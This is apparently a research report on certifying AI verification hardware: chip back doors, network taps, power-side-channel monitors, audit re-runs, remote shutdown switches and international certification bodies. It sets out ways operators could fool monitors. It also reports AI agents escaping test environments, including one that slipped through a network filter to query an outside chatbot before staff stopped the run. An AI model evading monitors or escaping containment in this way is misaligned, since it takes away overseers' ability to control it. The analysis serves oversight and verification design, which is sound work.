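
### Nobody keeps a hidden means of access

The owner has its own reasons to distrust the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A certificate from an American laboratory would have done little to reassure the regulator.

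It is very difficult to prove that a chip has no back door. A tester can try a million inputs without hitting the one that opens it, and a deliberately weakened random number generator can look like an ordinary mistake. The best available evidence is a small, public design that experts from both sides have read, along with scans showing that the chips match it. The owner can also limit what the security processor sends out, since a device that can transmit only a few agreed numbers can't leak a whole model quickly.

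An ordinary evaluation would find some hidden functions, because the laboratory looks for ways around the security rules. But the laboratory generally assumes that the vendor wants a secure product and supplies honest documents. That assumption fails if the vendor's government has ordered a back door. The laboratory might also be subject to the same government.

Some access is open, because chip makers normally approve the firmware for their own products. A vendor under pressure could therefore sign a version that reports falsely or spies on the owner. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the vendor's key and transferring this authority to whoever verifies the agreement. That protects the relying state but exposes the owner, so requiring both to sign every update would be safer. Either side could then block an urgent security fix, so they would have to agree in advance on what happens if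 one does. The power to switch off chips remotely would make those terms even harder to settle.

### Keys and algorithms that can be replaced

If the factory creates a chip's signing key, it can keep a copy and sign false reports in the chip's name. The chip can instead generate its own key, so that the key never has to leave it. But key generation on the chip can also fail, as it did with ROCA. Ordinary evaluations usually check how a device generates, stores and erases its keys. They pay less attention to whether anyone can replace the keys, or the algorithms that use them, a decade later.

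On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers (The Record, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, December 2026). An internal Claude model found the results, and the proofs are machine-checked. Three papers support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack.

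The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the work grows far more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised continuing the move to methods that resist quantum computers. On 3 December, NIST said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

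ML-DSA is a standard for digital signatures, so a new AI chip might well use it to sign reports. Nobody needs to scrap such a chip today. But a designer who fixed the algorithm permanently in the chip would be relying on no attack breaking it during the chip's life, and the panel expects the current attack to improve. Keeping the older algorithms is no safer, because a large quantum computer could break the most common ones.

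Replacing an algorithm is difficult because the replacement arrives as new firmware, which the chip accepts if it has a valid signature. An attacker who can forge that signature can install firmware too. The code that checks the first signature also often sits in permanent memory, which nobody can change after manufacture.

One solution is to require every update to carry two signatures based on unrelated mathematics. One might use lattices and the other hash functions, which compute the kind of fingerprint used in attestation. An attacker would have to break both, and if one failed, the parties could rely on the other while they installed a replacement.

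A laboratory could test this by declaring one algorithm broken, giving its attackers the corresponding secret key, and checking that they cannot install their own firmware and that the legitimate parties can still move the chip to a new algorithm. The relying state should also keep its own dated copies of the reports it receives, because otherwise someone who later breaks the signature could forge a report and backdate it.

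## What would a certificate for monitoring equipment have to prove?

A relying state can monitor a rival's chips from outside as well as using the chips' own reports. Network taps can copy or fingerprint the data on a cable, and sensors can measure physical signs such as power use. The state can then check the operator's signed records by re-running a sample of the declared work.

A certificate for such a system would have to cover four claims:

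- Nothing relevant bypasses the instruments.
- The records are complete, and nobody has altered them.
- The parties know how often the instruments miss a violation or raise a false alarm.
- The instruments disclose no more than the parties agreed.

A laboratory can test on a bench whether a device alters its records or leaks secrets. To establish the device's error rates, the laboratory has to measure real AI chips in operation. A bench test cannot rule out that something in a particular building bypasses the device.

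### Simple devices beside complex chips

A separate monitor can do one narrow job, and its maker does not have to trade security against speed. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate that separate devices might be ready after as little as several months of focused work. A new feature in AI chips would need several years to reach a meaningful share of them. Older factories could make many of the separate devices, possibly with both sides taking part, and inspectors could attach them to chips already in use.

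But Baker and colleagues note that dedicated security hardware has a poor record too. They think such devices best suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing, because measurements from outside also leave a margin of error.

### Taps on the network links

Bandwidth is the main obstacle to tapping the connections closest to the chips. These carry terabytes a second, and chip makers would have to redesign them to fit a tap. Connections between servers carry closer to 100 gigabytes a second, but one tap there would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it would have to record only a random sample or process the data immediately. If the operator encrypts the traffic, the tap is of little use unless they share the keys.

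*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping only the links between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the data that enters or leaves, and sends the relying state only the hashes. The operator stores the data. If the relying state later asks about a hash, the operator must produce data that matches it and show which declared job the data came from.

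The design avoids the warhead inspectors' problem of needing an instrument both sides could trust. The relying state can supply the processor that computes the hashes, and a passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that processor sends out. Because the operator has the original data, it can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Cankaya adds in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap which only collects evidence can be simple enough for people to inspect physically.

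Cankaya and colleagues had not yet built the device when they published the design. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, some 2,500 times slower than a typical 100-gigabit link. Other researchers have built related equipment that can run at the speed of such links.

Even a working gateway could let hidden data out, because re-running a model does not always reproduce its output exactly, and the small unexplained differences could carry data. In the worst case, according to the paper, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives identical results each time would reduce how much could leak. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published such software for a frontier model, reportedly with little loss of speed.

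The gateway also does not prevent hidden work inside the data centre. It only makes the results harder to get out.

### What power readings reveal

Training a model and running a finished one draw power in different patterns. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. It distinguished training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data.

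They then disguised the training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule raised that to at least 98 percent. An operator might find a fifth disguise, and the test covered only one chip.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded how the chip behaved during permitted work and set the monitor to raise an alarm at anything different. On one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

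That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate a hall of 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be quite different, because one alarm is too few to estimate it well. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once, since a large training run needs thousands of chips. A certificate should therefore state the error rates for a whole hall, with the chips and software its operator uses.

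The method also depends on the reference recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time, so inspectors would notice the mistake. A corrupted recording is more dangerous, because the monitor can then miss hidden training without raising any alarms. Inspectors can check the monitor by running known training on the chip, much as the OPCW uses control samples, but this does not expose every corrupted recording. The certificate would have to cover both the sensor and how the inspectors made the recording.

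Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss if the operator tried to deceive it. In the worst case this was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, so the meter set almost no limit. That figure assumes the worst value for every unknown, a combination that may be impossible in practice, but they found that an operator could still hide at least 41 percent of declared capacity. Re-running the declared work and applying the tightest restrictions they considered lowered the limit to 5.9 percent, which is the capacity of 590 chips in a hall of 10,000.

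### One training run, from log to re-run

Suppose an operator with 10,000 AI chips declares that 4,000 of them spent 30 days training one model. The relying state could check this in seven steps, and a false record could enter at any of them:

1. The operator declares the code, the data and the chips it will use. The declaration may be false from the start, so the later steps have to test it.
2. Taps fingerprint the traffic during the run. The record will have a gap if some data takes a path without a tap or if a tap fails.
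3. The operator stores the full records and regular checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and seals them by handing over their hashes. Any later change will show, but the operator could have sealed a false record.
4. The relying state picks pieces of the run at random, after the sealing. An operator who could predict the choice would need honest records only for those pieces.
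5. The operator brings the chosen records to a data centre that both sides trust, where a computer compares them with the hashes. A rigged computer could accept a substitute.
6. The data centre re-runs the chosen pieces and compares the results. A rigged chip could confirm a false result. The operator might also have constructed a record that reproduces correctly although the run never happened, and researchers do not yet have a complete set of tests to rule this out.
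7. The relying state adds up all the declared work and compares it with what the hall could have done. A false total could hide work that the operator never declared.

The last step is necessary because nobody can re-run a job that has no record. Over 30 days the hall provides 7.2 million chip-hours, and the declared run accounts for 2.88 million. The operator has to explain the other 4.32 million with other jobs or idle time. If the total is uncertain by 10 percent, the operator could hide 1,000 chips working for the whole month. The uncertainty could easily be that large, because chips run at anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of their theoretical speed, depending on the job and the software.

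How much the relying state has to re-run depends on how finely the operator divides the records. If 1 percent of the run is false and the operator divided it into 1,000 pieces, the relying state would have to re-run 258 of them, about a quarter of the run, for a 95 percent chance of picking a false one. With a million pieces, 299 would be enough, or 0.03 percent. But each re-run has to start from a checkpoint, so the data centre may also have to repeat the work between that checkpoint and the chosen piece. Saving more checkpoints reduces this extra work but takes more storage.

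*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a working prototype of sealing and re-running, built for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model (adapt a finished model with further training). A checkpoint must contain the model, the internal state of the training algorithm and the random number generator, and the exact position in the data. Using such checkpoints, the prototype reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. It also caught a false record in a random audit.

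The odds of catching a small violation were poor, however. If ten steps in a run of 200 are false, re-running ten at random has a 41 percent chance of including at least one of them, but the chance falls to 5 percent if only one step is false. Xia and colleagues therefore concentrated on steps with unusual statistics. This reduced audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two tests with false training settings, but increased it by 38 percent when the false steps looked ordinary. The auditor could also see the customer's model and data, which a rival state would not allow.

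A genuine mismatch does not prove that the operator cheated. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from June 2026, Cankaya points out that a cosmic ray or a software error can also change a result. The checks deter nobody if the operator can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the relying state treats every error as a violation. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a procedure for finding the cause, in which the operator discloses more and more information until they find it.

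### The trusted data centre's own chips

The re-runs need a place where the relying state trusts the results and the operator trusts that its secrets will stay inside. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. In Baker and colleagues' version, the relying state supplies the computers and secures them against tampering, while the operator controls what leaves the building, including any storage devices staff might carry out.

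It would need only about 100 similar chips, working continuously, to re-run 1 percent of the work of a fully used hall of 10,000 chips.

Choosing the chips is the harder problem. The relying state would like to use the same model of chip as the operator, because different chips can give slightly different results. But if a company on the operator's side made them, they might contain a hidden function that confirms false records. Chips from the relying state's side avoid that danger, but the operator may suspect that they leak its secrets. The two sides chose separate monitors partly to avoid having to trust complex chips, but they still need trustworthy chips to check what the monitors recorded. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify chips during design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

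The parties can reduce this problem but not solve it. They could run the same piece on chips from both sides and investigate any difference. The relying state could also imitate the operator's chips on its own processors. Imitating a whole AI chip can take about 10,000 times as much computing, so this is practical only for very small samples. But Xia and colleagues mention a system called Hawkeye that uses an ordinary processor to exactly reproduce an Nvidia chip's matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI.

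Protecting the operator's secrets may be easier than proving that the chips compute correctly. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology, including links that carry data in only one direction, could already protect AI models from the most capable states. In a demonstration described by Lawfare, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data that none of them had to reveal. But they were not rivals, and the method relied on security features in the hardware.

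Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises a later status report by Amodo Design, the company that hosted the H200 for the power tests. The algorithms for re-running work had advanced significantly, but Amodo rated the security of the servers that would run them "not on track", and nobody had started testing the re-runs against determined attackers. Lucid is promoting its own testbed, so it has an interest in pointing out such gaps.

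### Completeness belongs to the site

Suppose a data centre has 12 cables to the outside world and certified taps on 11 of them. Even if all 11 taps work, their records are accurate, and every product certificate is correct, the relying state knows nothing about what passed through the twelfth cable.

A product certificate cannot close this gap, because the laboratory examines only the tap, not the building. A power meter has the same limitation if the building has a second supply. Somebody has to go to the site, trace every cable and power line, and make sure nobody adds another later. In the Ware Report's terms, this is installation certification, with recertification for as long as the agreement lasts.

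In his working paper, Cankaya treats physical security as a precondition. He would continuously monitor the perimeter, the cabling of the taps, everyone who enters or leaves, and any suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would also check randomly chosen parts of the equipment. Guarding the exits of a rival's site has a precedent. According to the LessWrong post *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, where they X-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile. But a missile is much easier to find than a thin optical fibre or a memory card. Amodo also rated physical security and the methods for confirming that taps are correctly installed "not on track".

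Scher and Thiergart argue that more access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately if the operator's government let them in. But like a location check, these measures would not show what the chips are computing.

Thorough coverage could also be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that a small margin of error might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. One for each server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. For a $30,000 chip, those limits are $3,000 and $300. Harack and colleagues say the cost and time needed to install such network devices at scale are still unknown.

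Even complete monitoring of one site proves nothing about other sites. Harack and colleagues assume that a state will be able to spread a large training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so monitoring has to include the small ones. A commenter in the online discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* expects that very large data centres will probably make this kind of training unnecessary. That may be true for an honest operator, but a state hiding a run would have good reason to spread it out anyway. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for undeclared sites by tracking random samples of AI chips from factory to destruction. Chips sold before the tracking began would be harder to account for.

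## What would a certificate for a shutdown system have to prove?

Monitoring can reveal to a relying state that a rival is breaking an agreement, but something else has to stop the work. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of large AI models to be able to shut them down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Pressure for such controls grew in 2026, after several AI models got out of their test environments. On 18 September Newsom signed an order directing officials to work towards a "kill switch" for the most capable models and to test it regularly, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). The order did not yet require companies to have one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces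 world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Jason Goldman, one of the experts Newsom appointed, listed whether a model can be reliably shut down among the hardest questions in AI safety governance.

A certificate would have to prove both that the system stops the work when an authorized person orders it to and that it does not stop the work at any other time. Making a system better at one often makes it worse at the other.

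### What to stop

| What stops | How | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| A job | Software refuses it any more computing or model output | Other jobs, and programs that this job started elsewhere |
| A chip | A security processor blocks it, or blown fuses disable it for good | The same job on other chips |
| A data centre | A controller cuts the power or the network links | Copies of the model at other sites |

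Stopping a job is quick and can easily be reversed, but it depends on the operator's own software, so it helps only when the operator wants to stop, such as after losing control of a model. A stop mechanism built into the chip, as in the flexHEG design, could halt the job against the operator's wishes as long as no one breaches the enclosure.

Cutting the power doesn't require trusting the chips. But data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running when the power fails, and the controller has to disconnect those too. Large models also run in data centres around the world that are built to avoid any single point of failure. Stan notes that a company may not control all of these data centres.

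### Who or what triggers it

An operator can stop a device by sending it a signed command. The device checks the signature and stops. This is fast, but anyone who can block the message can prevent the stop, because the device keeps running unless it receives the command.

An expiring licence instead lets the chip run only while the licence is valid, so the issuer can stop the chip by not renewing it. Petrie and colleagues suggest such licences for computations above a certain size. An owner who blocks messages can then keep the chip running only until its current licence expires. If licences last 30 days, a decision to stop takes effect after 15 days on average and 30 at most. One-day licences would stop chips much sooner, but a two-day failure at the licensing office would stop every chip. The chip also needs a clock that its owner cannot slow down.

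In a voting scheme, the chip stores the public keys of several parties and accepts an instruction only if enough of them sign it. The parties can vote on stopping the chip or on renewing its licence. If four of five parties must sign, any two can block a shutdown by refusing to sign a stop order, or cause one by refusing to sign a renewal.

American proposals so far rely on orders. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave companies in control of the switch, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. California's November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and the governor-elect has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's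 AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Each proposal gives an American company or government control over shutdown, which a foreign state would be unlikely to accept for its own chips.

### Failing to stop, and stopping by mistake

On 20 September 2026, a training run at OpenAI failed to stop automatically when it should have. An AI agent had found a gap in the network filter around its closed test environment and was sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

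A month earlier OpenAI had announced that it would halt any flagged process unless staff could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If that rule already applied to this run, the run continued for about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

OpenAI has also had the opposite problem. In July 2025 a faulty code change reached a group of control computers that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some live services. As a result, ChatGPT's search function produced many errors for about 35 minutes, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search*. OpenAI traced another disruption, which lasted 30 minutes, to the release of a protective circuit breaker. While the breaker was pausing some scheduling, automated systems kept queuing changes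 based on outdated information. When OpenAI released the breaker, all the changes ran at once and took several inference engines, the programs that run finished models, out of service together. A certificate should therefore cover restarting as well as stopping.

Those stops were accidents and lasted about half an hour. A rival that could stop chips on purpose would have a weapon. If a country's banks and hospitals depended on 100,000 chips that a rival could switch off, the rival could threaten to do so in a crisis, or do it and call it a malfunction afterwards.

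Remote shutdown has already played a small part in a war. CNN reported that in 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, to Chechnya, where they found that someone had locked it remotely. Few people outside Russia objected, but any buyer of foreign equipment might wonder whether the seller could lock that equipment too.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

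China raised this worry about American AI chips on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had reported that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability.

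Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on 5 August in a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He also argued that nobody should build such controls, because they would give hackers a single point to attack. He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He thought the remote-wipe function on phones, which some people had cited as a model, was not comparable because the phone's owner controls it.

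His argument is strong against a switch that one company or government controls, but weaker against one that needs several signatures, particularly if the owner's government holds one of the keys. The denial is hard to check. Nvidia could presumably sign a firmware update that disables its chips, although the owner would have to install it. China's motives are unclear too, because its authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20, which also helped Chinese chip makers.

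Since then the argument has moved from shutdown to tracking. When Nvidia presented software for monitoring large numbers of chips in December 2025, it said that installation was optional and that the software could read data but not control the chips. In November 2026 Nvidia made its location tool, which had been optional, compulsory for foreign neoclouds. The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require an off-switch. As of early December 2026 there appears to be no public evidence that Nvidia's chips contain a remote off-switch, and no independent examination that would rule one out.

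### How often a switch fails by chance

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers equipment that sits idle until an emergency, such as the controller that closes a valve when the pressure in a chemical reactor rises too high. A fault in such a device can go unnoticed until the device is needed. The standard therefore uses the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the device does not work when needed, averaged over the time between tests.

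Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next test, and *T* the time between tests. At a time *t* after a successful test, the chance that the system has already failed is about λ*t*. This chance rises steadily from zero to λ*T*, so its average is half the final value:

PFD ≈ λ*T* / 2.

At one such failure per million hours, yearly tests (every 8,760 hours) give a failure probability of about 0.0044 per demand, or one failure in 230 demands. Monthly tests (every 730 hours) give about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. The formula assumes that λ*T* is small, that each test finds every fault, and that repairs are quick.

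A second switch helps if either one can stop the hall. With yearly tests and independent failures, the probability that both have failed averages (λ*T*)²/3, or about 0.000026. But if one failure in ten disables both switches, perhaps through a shared power supply, the probability rises to about 0.00046, 18 times as high. The second switch also adds to the risk of stopping the hall by mistake. Many plants use three switches and shut down when any two of them trip.

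### Why the figure does not cover sabotage

The formula assumes that failures happen at random, regardless of whether anyone needs the switch, but a saboteur can choose when it fails. An operator could disconnect the switch an hour after it passes its monthly test, or alter its software so that it responds to test orders but not to real ones. The chance that it fails when the real order comes is then close to 1, while the calculation still gives 0.00037.

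Software errors do not fit the formula well either, because the same error recurs whenever the same conditions do. IEC 61508 addresses these errors by prescribing careful development. It also calls for an analysis of security threats if an attack is foreseeable, but this analysis does not produce a failure rate.

In 2017 attackers put malware, later named Triton, into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were of a type certified for the third of the standard's four safety levels. The malware could cause either kind of failure. It could have prevented a shutdown in an emergency, but an apparent mistake by the attackers instead made the controllers shut down the plant when nothing was wrong. The investigation of that shutdown exposed the intrusion.

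### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI has since built a new system for stopping its research jobs. The company outlined its safeguards on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The system stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a stop order. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

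The news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) explains how the halt system, Control Room, works. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the inference engine checks the job's permission and refuses the request. Stopping a job this way can take up to 35 seconds because the engine caches recent permissions. OpenAI aims to make the stop immediate.

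If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. OpenAI has therefore accepted more mistaken stops in return for fewer missed ones. That is a sensible choice for research, where an outage mostly causes delays.

The 35 seconds run from the order, not from the alert. In September the two and a half hours ran from the alert, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. A faster final step would not have helped if nothing had given the order. Before relying on the system, an outside certifier would need to see:

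- A full list of the jobs that need Control Room's permission, and attempts to run a job without it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system as connecting every research job that runs a model, while 凤凰网 reports that it covers all frontier research and that OpenAI is still extending it to other research. Public services have separate shutdown procedures.
- The times from alert to last output in every drill and real incident, including the slowest.
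- An explanation of why the automatic stop failed in September, and a test that repeats those conditions.
- Tests in which the certifier switches off Control Room, cuts its network connection and corrupts the stored permissions.
- Evidence of what continues after the output stops, such as a program that the agent has already started on another computer.
- A list of everyone who can order a stop, cancel one or change the software, and evidence that the company's AI models cannot do any of these.

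A rival state would need more than this, because even perfect results would show only that OpenAI can stop its own models when it wants to.

### Drills that look like real orders

A shutdown switch between rivals needs live drills on working equipment, at times the operator cannot predict. Drill orders should be identical to real ones, including their signatures and format, so that the operator cannot tell them apart, much as a chemical laboratory cannot tell a control sample from a real one. An operator who ignored a real order would then have to risk ignoring a drill.

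In a hall of 10,000 chips, inspectors could stop a randomly chosen tenth for an hour each month. This would lose 1,000 of the month's 7.3 million chip-hours, though the loss would be larger if a large training run had to return to its last checkpoint. If the drill exercised the parts responsible for 90 percent of the dangerous failures, and a full test covered the rest once a year, the average probability of failure on demand would be about 0.00077, roughly twice the figure for full monthly tests.

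Proving that a switch is reliable through drills alone would also take a long time. To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.44 percent of demands, a certifier would need about 680 consecutive successful drills, which would take almost 57 years at one a month. The certifier would have to combine drills with an examination of the design and with results from many identical switches.

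### Power and communication

The switch needs its own battery and should not share control software with the data centre it has to stop. OpenAI's outage in July 2025 shows how a change meant for one group of machines can mistakenly reach another through shared controls. Shutdown orders should also have at least two routes to the switch, such as a fibre cable and a satellite link.

But the operator controls the building and may be able to cut both routes. Losing both should therefore start a countdown that ends by shutting the hall down, as an expiring licence does. Too short a countdown would let an enemy stop the hall by cutting a cable and jamming a satellite signal, while too long a countdown would give the operator time to finish the forbidden work.

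### Keys held by several parties

Suppose five parties each hold a key. Each key has a 2 percent chance of being stolen within a year, and each holder has a 5 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If these events are independent, the number of signatures required has a large effect on both kinds of failure:

| Signatures required to stop | Thieves could stop the chips within a year | A justified order fails |
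|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.38% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 4 | under 0.001% | 2.3% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 23% |

The calculation that makes three signatures look like a good compromise leaves out politics. Three allies among the five signers could stop a fourth party's chips whenever they liked. The owner's government might therefore insist that every order carry its own signature, but it could then veto any order against itself. A licence that needs both sides' signatures removes that veto but lets the rival stop the chips by refusing to renew. Adding keys protects against stolen keys and absent signers, but it does not settle which side should prevail when the two disagree.

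### A defined safe state

The certificate also has to define the safe state, meaning the condition the equipment must be in after it stops. In a chemical plant the safe state may be a closed valve. For a large data centre, cutting the power can disrupt the grid. In July 2024 about 60 data centres in Northern Virginia switched to their backup supplies after a fault on a power line, and the grid suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. Grid operators had to act to keep the voltage from rising too far.

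A delay of a few minutes would let the operator save its work and warn the grid, but it would also give a dangerous model or a cheating operator the same few minutes. The parties could agree on a staged shutdown in which the hall first loses its outside connections, then saves a checkpoint under seal, and then powers down.

If the switch only loses contact, a milder state that stops large training jobs but keeps finished models running may be enough. Petrie and colleagues include "irrevocably allowed workloads" among their possible baseline rules, which might keep a hospital's system running whatever the other parties decide. A laboratory could test whether the equipment reaches each state within the agreed time, but the parties would have to decide which states are safe.

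### Limits on the trigger

Each order should name the chips it covers and carry a number and an expiry date, so that nobody can record an old order and reuse it. A remote order should be able to block a chip only temporarily. In the flexHEG design, the key-erasing circuit is self-contained, so nobody should be able to trigger it remotely, but a certifier should still test this by trying to trigger it.

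The number of signatures required could also rise with the size of the order. Two parties might be enough to stop one job for a day, while stopping all of a country's chips might require four of the five. That would make the switch much less useful as a weapon, but also slower to use in an emergency that involved the whole country.

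## What kind of body could issue certificates that rival states accept?

Someone has to test the chips, monitors and switches, certify them, and suspend the certificates when a flaw appears. No existing organisation could do this for rival states. The Recognition Arrangement has no laboratories or inspectors of its own, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it.

Harack and colleagues describe three ways to organise the checking and do not favour any of them. In direct verification, a state or an international organisation examines another state's equipment itself. In jurisdictional certification, an international body checks only whether a state has written the agreed rules into its own law, and national regulators check the companies. Civil aviation and shipping have similar arrangements. In peer certification, states send teams of experts to assess each other, as members of the Financial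 Action Task Force do for its rules against money laundering. A relying state will probably prefer direct verification because it gives better information, while the inspected state will probably prefer one of the others because they protect its secrets.

Checking only the national regulator would be too weak for AI control infrastructure, because the regulator may answer to a government that wants to cheat. Outside inspectors have to examine the equipment and the sites.

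### Nine rules and their costs

Each rule in the table answers a failure in an existing scheme.

| What went wrong | The rule that answers it | What the rule costs |
|---|---|---|
| Factories in Gujarat paid their own auditors, who reported false readings | A common fund pays the laboratories | States must agree on their shares, and a large contributor can threaten to stop paying |
| Vendors could pick a lenient laboratory | The body assigns laboratories at random from those with the right skills | A vendor must show its design to a laboratory it did not choose |
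| Laboratories missed EUCLEAK for 14 years, and nobody measured how much else they missed | Laboratories must keep finding planted flaws, as OPCW laboratories must keep identifying hidden chemicals | Vendors must secretly build flawed test devices, and good laboratories will sometimes fail in public |
| Neither side trusts a certificate that only the other side's laboratories support | Laboratories from both sides examine the same device | Each side learns how the device works, and the laboratory fees at least double |
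| Windows met a profile that assumed friendly users | Relying states write the profile and assume a hostile owner | Fewer products pass, and they cost more |
| A product certificate does not cover the building or a cable without a tap | The body also certifies each site and keeps inspecting it | Foreign inspectors need lasting access to sensitive buildings |
| British banks relied on a secret report about insecure card terminals | The body publishes what it tested, found and left out | Attackers read the reports too |
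| Certificates could outlast the discovery of a serious flaw | Certificates expire on a fixed date, and a credible report of a flaw suspends them | One flaw can affect thousands of devices on the same day |
| American sanctions cut Huawei's evaluators off from the products they had to examine | A state must give long notice before leaving, and access continues until the notice ends | A state has to admit a rival's inspectors after relations have broken down |

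A small levy on AI chips could pay for the laboratories. A levy of $30 on a $30,000 chip, or 0.1 percent, would raise $120 million a year if four million chips were sold. Even if a two-sided evaluation cost $5 million, several times the old price of an EAL4 evaluation, the levy would pay for 24 a year, but not for site inspections as well. The chipmakers would pay the same amount whatever the laboratories found. But much of the money would come from one American company's sales, and the US government could halt the evaluations by blocking the payments, so the fund should keep at least a year's budget in reserve.

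Arms-control treaties offer some guidance on notice periods for withdrawal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months, and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required six. The United States gave notice under the 1987 treaty in February 2019 and had left by August. For AI, the period should be longer than a state would need to gain a decisive lead after leaving, but nobody can estimate that time well. A notice period also restrains only a state that honours it. Harack and colleagues suggest a firmer commitment, in which each state would keep some of its computing chips in a neutral country and risk losing them if it withdrew.

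### Two sides, one device

Suppose the United States and China both plan to install the same network recorder. The certification body takes several recorders from ordinary production instead of accepting samples the maker picked. It then draws one laboratory from an American list, one from a Chinese list and one from a third country. All three have passed recent blind tests.

The laboratories work separately and start from scratch, because repeated evaluations that build on each other add little. Each laboratory deposits a fingerprint of its finished report before it sees the other two reports, so it can't copy a result or drop a finding after learning that the others missed it.

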